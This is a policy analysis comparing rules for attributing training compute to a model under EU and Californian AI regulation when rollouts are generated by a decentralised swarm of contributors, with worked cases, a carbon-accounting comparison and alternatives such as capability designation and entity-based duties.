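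Cryptography can make the score more trustworthy, but not more informative about compute. With *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a developer can prove that a model reaches a claimed level of performance on inputs the auditor chooses, without revealing the weights. For the parts of the calculation that the method covers, a proof took between 16 and 131 seconds, depending on the model's size. Xia and colleagues note that the proving time does not depend on the number of training steps. Because the proof would be equally valid after ten steps or ten million, a regulator can't calculate the training compute from the score, though a surprisingly good score is a reason to ask for the missing figures.

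## Which attribution rule would work best?

The most workable of five possible attribution rules is to count all the compute towards the model and place the duty on whoever releases it, with an exemption for small modifications. It is the only rule that requires anyone to assess systemic risk in hypothetical case B.

The candidates are:

1. *The hardware rule.* Each party's total is the computing that its own machines performed.
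2. *The updates rule.* The coordinator counts its own weight updates, and nobody counts the rollouts.
3. *The coordinator rule.* All the rollouts enter the coordinator's total, whoever generated them.
4. *The model rule.* The base model, the updates and the rollouts make up one total for the model, and whoever releases the model has any duty that this total triggers.
5. *The shares rule.* The participants divide the model's total according to their shares in the project.

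The EU guidelines come closest to the coordinator rule, combined with the one-third criterion for people who modify someone else's model.

### Results for cases A and B

In both cases, the coordinator modifies another developer's base model with the help of a thousand contributors and releases the result. The modification takes 43% as much compute as the base model in case A and 17% in case B, or 8% and 3% if rollouts aren't counted.

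For the shares rule, suppose the coordinator owns 18% of the model and the contributors own the other 82% equally, in line with the computing each did during the run.

Outside the model rule, the table keeps the one-third criterion as the test of whether a modifier becomes a provider.

| Rule (amounts in 10²⁴ FLOP) | Who gains a duty in case A? | Who gains a duty in case B? |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Nobody. The coordinator has 0.27 and each contributor 0.0012. | Nobody. The amounts are the same. |
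| Updates | Nobody. The modification is 8% of the base and the model's total is 3.77. | Nobody. The modification is 3% and the total is 9.27. |
| Coordinator | The coordinator, with ordinary provider duties. The modification is 43% and the total is 5.00. | Nobody. The total is 10.50, but the modification is only 17%. |
| Model | The coordinator, as releaser, with ordinary provider duties. The total is 5.00. | The coordinator, as releaser, with systemic-risk duties. The total is 10.50. |
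| Shares | Nobody. The coordinator has 0.90 and each contributor 0.0041. | Nobody. The coordinator has 1.89 and each contributor 0.0086. |

In every row, the base model's developer keeps its existing duties for that model. Both models are far below the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

The coordinator rule imposes duties only in the case where less is at stake. The coordinator has the limited duties of a modifier in case A but none in case B, where the model is presumptively risky.

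These results depend on the example's assumption that generating rollouts takes a large share of the arithmetic. If the rollouts took only a third as much arithmetic as the updates, counting them would not change anyone's duties under any of the five rules.

### Does the total track capability?

*Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends training compute as a regulatory measure because it indicates risk, is easy to calculate, is hard to circumvent and can be verified by outsiders. The choice of attribution rule can determine whether training compute keeps each of these advantages.

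The hardware and shares rules do worst on capability. If the coordinator in case B recruited two thousand contributors instead of one thousand, each contributor's figure would halve, but the model would be the same.

The updates rule gives a stable figure but can leave out most of the compute. For AlphaGo Zero, it would count about 0.2% of the total. A coordinator could also shift work into the uncounted part by generating many more attempts and training on only the best. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns of similar loopholes, arguing that developers could hide substantial parts of their work if regulators let them count only the end-to-end training run or leave out discarded branches of development.

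Heim and Koessler nevertheless make the best case for the updates rule, because they would exclude all compute used after pre-training. They argue that the research linking compute to performance measured only pre-training compute, and that later stages use little. Downstream developers also fine-tune the same model many times, so somebody would have to recalculate the total after each change.

Their point about size is weaker now. In 2024 they put fine-tuning at about 1% of pre-training compute, with 14% as the largest case they knew. A year later Erben and colleagues cited an estimate that DeepSeek had spent about 20% of the budget for its reasoning model R1 on post-training. Heim and Koessler also report that such techniques can improve a model as much as five to twenty times more training compute would, which is a good reason not to ignore them. Their worry about endless recalculation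 still holds and is the main difficulty for the model rule.

None of the five rules can make compute a precise measure of capability. Ansari argues in *Beyond Training* that training compute does not determine the capability of the most advanced models, since a model can also gain ability by computing for longer when people use it. Ansari still considers compute thresholds useful for a first screening. The model rule suits that purpose because it gives equally trained models the same total.

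### Knowing, checking and splitting

The updates rule is the easiest to apply. The coordinator runs the trainer and can measure its work directly, and proofs of training may one day let an outsider confirm that measurement. Under the hardware rule, each party can also measure its own compute, but a regulator would have to check a thousand small operators to learn anything about one model.

Under the shares rule, nobody can calculate their share of the compute alone. A contributor who owns 0.08% of the model needs the coordinator's total and an accurate register of owners. Any error in the total affects every share, and the register adds more errors.

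The coordinator and model rules both rely on the coordinator's estimate of other people's compute, and the model rule also requires the base model's total compute. This uncertainty is a drawback, though in case B counting the uploaded tokens was enough to show that the model exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP.

The rules differ more when the work is split. Under the hardware rule, a company that rented all its chips would have a compute total of zero, and its cloud provider's total would include every customer's compute. It would also become lawful to divide a run among several cloud providers, which is the form of evasion that worries Kryś and colleagues.

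Spreading the rollouts over more contributors makes no difference under the updates, coordinator or model rules. But the coordinator rule would not cover a chain of modifications that each stay just under a third. Under the model rule, each modifier inherits the previous modifier's total, so whoever takes that total past the threshold has the duty.

### A floor for small modifications

Without an exemption, the model rule would be far too broad. A student who spent an afternoon fine-tuning a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and uploaded the result would have to do a systemic-risk assessment.

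One solution is to keep the one-third criterion for models already above the threshold and set a lower floor for modifications that take a model past it. If the floor were 10% of the base model's compute, the coordinator in case B, at 17%, would have the duty. Without the rollouts, it would be at 3% and would not have the duty, so the rollouts must count towards the floor as well as the total.

The choice of 10% is a judgement about how much unassessed growth to tolerate. A base model just under 10×10²⁴ FLOP could reach almost 11×10²⁴ without anyone becoming responsible, compared with about 13.3×10²⁴ under the one-third criterion. To stop a chain of small modifications from exceeding these limits, the regulator would have to measure each one against the last assessed version or, if there was none, the original base model.

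The rule should also define "releaser" to include a coordinator who hands over a model for someone else to release. Otherwise, a coordinator could evade the rule by giving the weights to a penniless volunteer to upload.

### The carbon-accounting precedent

Companies that own a factory or an oil field together have faced a similar question about greenhouse gases. The 2004 edition of the Greenhouse Gas Protocol's *Corporate Standard*, from the business association WBCSD, lets them count emissions by ownership or by control. Under the "equity share" approach, a company counts emissions in proportion to its economic interest in an operation. Under the control approach, it counts all the emissions from operations it controls and none from the others.

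Control can be financial (directing an operation's policies to gain economic benefits from it) or operational (having full authority to introduce and carry out its operating policies).

The standard illustrates the difference with a fictional chemicals group, Holland Industries. Holland owns a third of Kahuna Chemicals and sets its operating policies, so it counts 33.3% of Kahuna's emissions by equity share and 100% by operational control. It owns 56% of Nallo, which sets its own policies, so it counts 56% of Nallo's emissions by equity share and none by operational control.

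The choice between ownership and operational control would also decide case B if the model had several owners. Suppose the coordinator owns 40% and two investors own 30% each. Under the ownership rule, their totals are 4.20×10²⁴, 3.15×10²⁴ and 3.15×10²⁴ FLOP, all far below the threshold. Under the operational control rule, the coordinator counts the full 10.50×10²⁴ FLOP.

WBCSD gives two practical reasons for regulation to assign responsibility to whoever controls an operation. Governments usually require this approach because the operator is generally the one who has to comply. Companies also have better access to data from operations they control, while collecting figures from joint operations they don't control can be slow and expensive. Both reasons favour making the coordinator responsible for the total rather than dividing it among the contributors.

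However, the result of applying this precedent depends on what counts as the "operation". A contributor has operational control of its own machine, since it can change the software or switch the machine off. If the machine is the operation, the precedent leads to the hardware rule. The coordinator is responsible only if the operation is the training run.

Carbon accounting tracks emissions by machine. A company with a graphics card in INTELLECT-2 would report the emissions from the card's electricity under "scope 2", the category for purchased power. For Prime Intellect, the same emissions would fall under "scope 3", which covers indirect emissions from sources that others own or control and which the 2004 standard made optional. This makes sense for carbon because emissions do the same harm whichever product they came from. A compute threshold is meant to identify capable models, so it is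 better to count compute by training run than by machine.

### Double counting

If one owner of a joint operation reports by equity share and another by control, some emissions are counted twice. WBCSD accepts this in voluntary reports as long as the companies disclose their approach, but not in emissions trading schemes or certain mandatory programmes. Trading schemes compare emissions with a cap, so counting a tonne twice distorts the comparison. The standard defines scopes 1 and 2 so that two companies never report the same emissions in the same scope, although one company's direct emissions can be another's scope 3.

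A compute threshold applies to one model at a time, so two parties can safely report the same rollouts if they label them. The coordinator in case B could report three lines:

- 0.27×10²⁴ FLOP on its own machines
- 1.23×10²⁴ FLOP on contributors' machines
- 9.00×10²⁴ FLOP inherited with the base model

The threshold would apply to the sum. A large paid contributor could report its own part of the second line, so that an auditor could compare it with the coordinator's figure.

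The Greenhouse Gas Protocol's *Corporate Standard Revisions* (2025) proposes to require companies to count emissions from the operations they control, and to remove the option of counting them by ownership share. This is partly because only 2% of the companies that publicly disclosed emissions through the reporting organisation CDP in 2023 used that option. Removing it would also make companies' figures easier to compare.

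The proposal recommends financial control as the main basis, with operational control as an alternative or a supplement. This recommendation would transfer badly to training that uses volunteers' machines. Under financial control, a company would count the entities in its consolidated financial statements, but a coordinator's accounts include none of its volunteers' machines.

A more useful idea in the draft is to prefer estimates likely to overstate emissions when uncertainty is high, a better figure isn't practicable, and caution suits the purpose of the report. Similarly, a coordinator whose range of estimates includes the threshold could assume that it has crossed it. The draft is not final, and GHG Protocol (2026) now plans a joint standard with the International Organization for Standardization, with a consultation in the second quarter of 2027 and publication in the last quarter of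 2028.

### Designation by capability

The European Commission can avoid the attribution problem by designating a model as posing systemic risk, whatever its training compute. According to its guidelines, the Commission can do this on its own initiative or when its scientific panel raises an alert, provided that the model matches the most advanced ones in what it can do or in its impact. The provider's duties begin when the Commission informs it of the designation, and the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months.

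Designation would work best for a swarm that produced a surprisingly strong model and kept poor records. The Commission could test the model without finding out who generated any of the rollouts. Erben and colleagues cite the power to designate as a reason the threshold doesn't have to be perfect.

But the Commission can only test a model that already exists. Heim and Koessler think capability tests indicate risk better than compute does, but are unsuitable as a first filter because nobody can run them early enough. If a small coordinator has already published the weights, designating the model can't retrieve them. The Commission must also address its decision to a provider, and the coordinator in case B is not normally one under the guidelines.

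The standard is also high. The Commission does not treat "most advanced" as a fixed level, so the standard rises as other developers improve their models. A model slightly above 10²⁵ FLOP might have no capabilities that would justify designation.

The coordinator could use the same fact in its defence. A provider whose model passes 10²⁵ FLOP may argue that the model still lacks the capabilities that the Act presumes, and the Commission will consider, among other things, how far the total exceeds the threshold. In case B the excess is 5%. The provider must prove its claim without relying on safety measures it has added, and it must meet its duties while the Commission decides. Even so, the procedure makes the model rule less harsh for a small coordinator, which might be able to end its systemic-risk duties this way.

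### Duties based on the size of the developer

Regulators could also base duties on the company rather than the model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes this for companies that develop the most powerful AI. Its sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

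They argue that training compute is becoming harder to define, for example because it is unclear whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic data for reinforcement learning. Either answer gives companies a way to stay just below the compute threshold, and states may answer differently. Inconsistency between states has become a more pressing concern. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a policy blueprint from the American advocacy group ARI, counts three states with laws on frontier safety frameworks.

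A spending test avoids these questions for large companies. It can also cover risks that a model's compute total doesn't measure, such as poor protection of research secrets. A company might try to split its spending among subsidiaries, but Ball and Ramakrishnan expect evasion to be obvious because so few companies work at the frontier. They also point out that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related businesses as one.

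A small coordinator with a large swarm would stay below the proposed $1 billion trigger without trying to. In case B, the contributors' chips, running at 3% of their peak speed, would need about five million chip-hours to generate the rollouts. At an assumed rental price of $4 per chip-hour, that time is worth about $20 million, or 2% of the trigger. If the contributors donated it, the coordinator would spend nothing on it. At the same price and speed, a swarm could perform about 6×10²⁵ FLOP before its work was worth $1 billion.

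Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that their approach would cover too little if dangerous abilities spread to developers behind the frontier. They argue that the leading companies would still need special rules, but admit they have no very good answer for everyone else. Their proposal is therefore a reasonable way to regulate large laboratories, but it does almost nothing to regulate swarms.

The revenue tests in American law have a similar effect. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that most duties in SB 53 apply only to large developers. Affiliates' revenue counts, so a company can't avoid these duties by moving its revenue to a subsidiary. But a coordinator that earns little doesn't qualify as a large developer, however much computing its contributors provide.

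SB 53's revenue test protects volunteer projects from paperwork designed for large companies. This is good policy only while swarms remain far behind the frontier. The law also keeps a compute threshold for deciding who is a frontier developer, and the revenue test only determines how many duties that developer has. Someone must therefore still work out whether donated rollouts put the coordinator over the compute threshold.

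### Duties at release

A release is easier to observe than a training run. Somebody uploads a file or opens a service, usually under a name, and a regulator can see this without hardware records. SB 53 requires a transparency report at release, for substantially modified frontier models as well as new ones, and a coordinator with no revenue could produce one because it covers basic matters. According to the law firm ZwillGen, these include the model's intended uses, the languages it supports and how to contact the developer.

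However, the duty applies only to frontier models, so regulators would still have to decide whose compute counts when determining whether a model meets that definition. A legislator could remove the threshold and require a short report for every general-purpose model. That would work for simple facts about the model, but applying the EU's systemic-risk duties to every model would burden thousands of small developers, which thresholds are meant to prevent.

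Duties that begin at release can also come too late. The European Commission partly addresses this for companies that keep a model to themselves by treating internal use as placing the model on the market if the use is essential to a product or service, or affects people's rights in the EU. But a swarm shares the model's weights during training. Every INTELLECT-2 contributor downloaded the current weights, and any of them could have published a copy before Prime Intellect did.

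The coordinator therefore needs some duties before release, and the model's running compute total is the most practical trigger for them. The coordinator knows when that total is approaching the threshold, and it can still stop issuing tasks. Once the weights are public, it can only assess the model, which it no longer controls.
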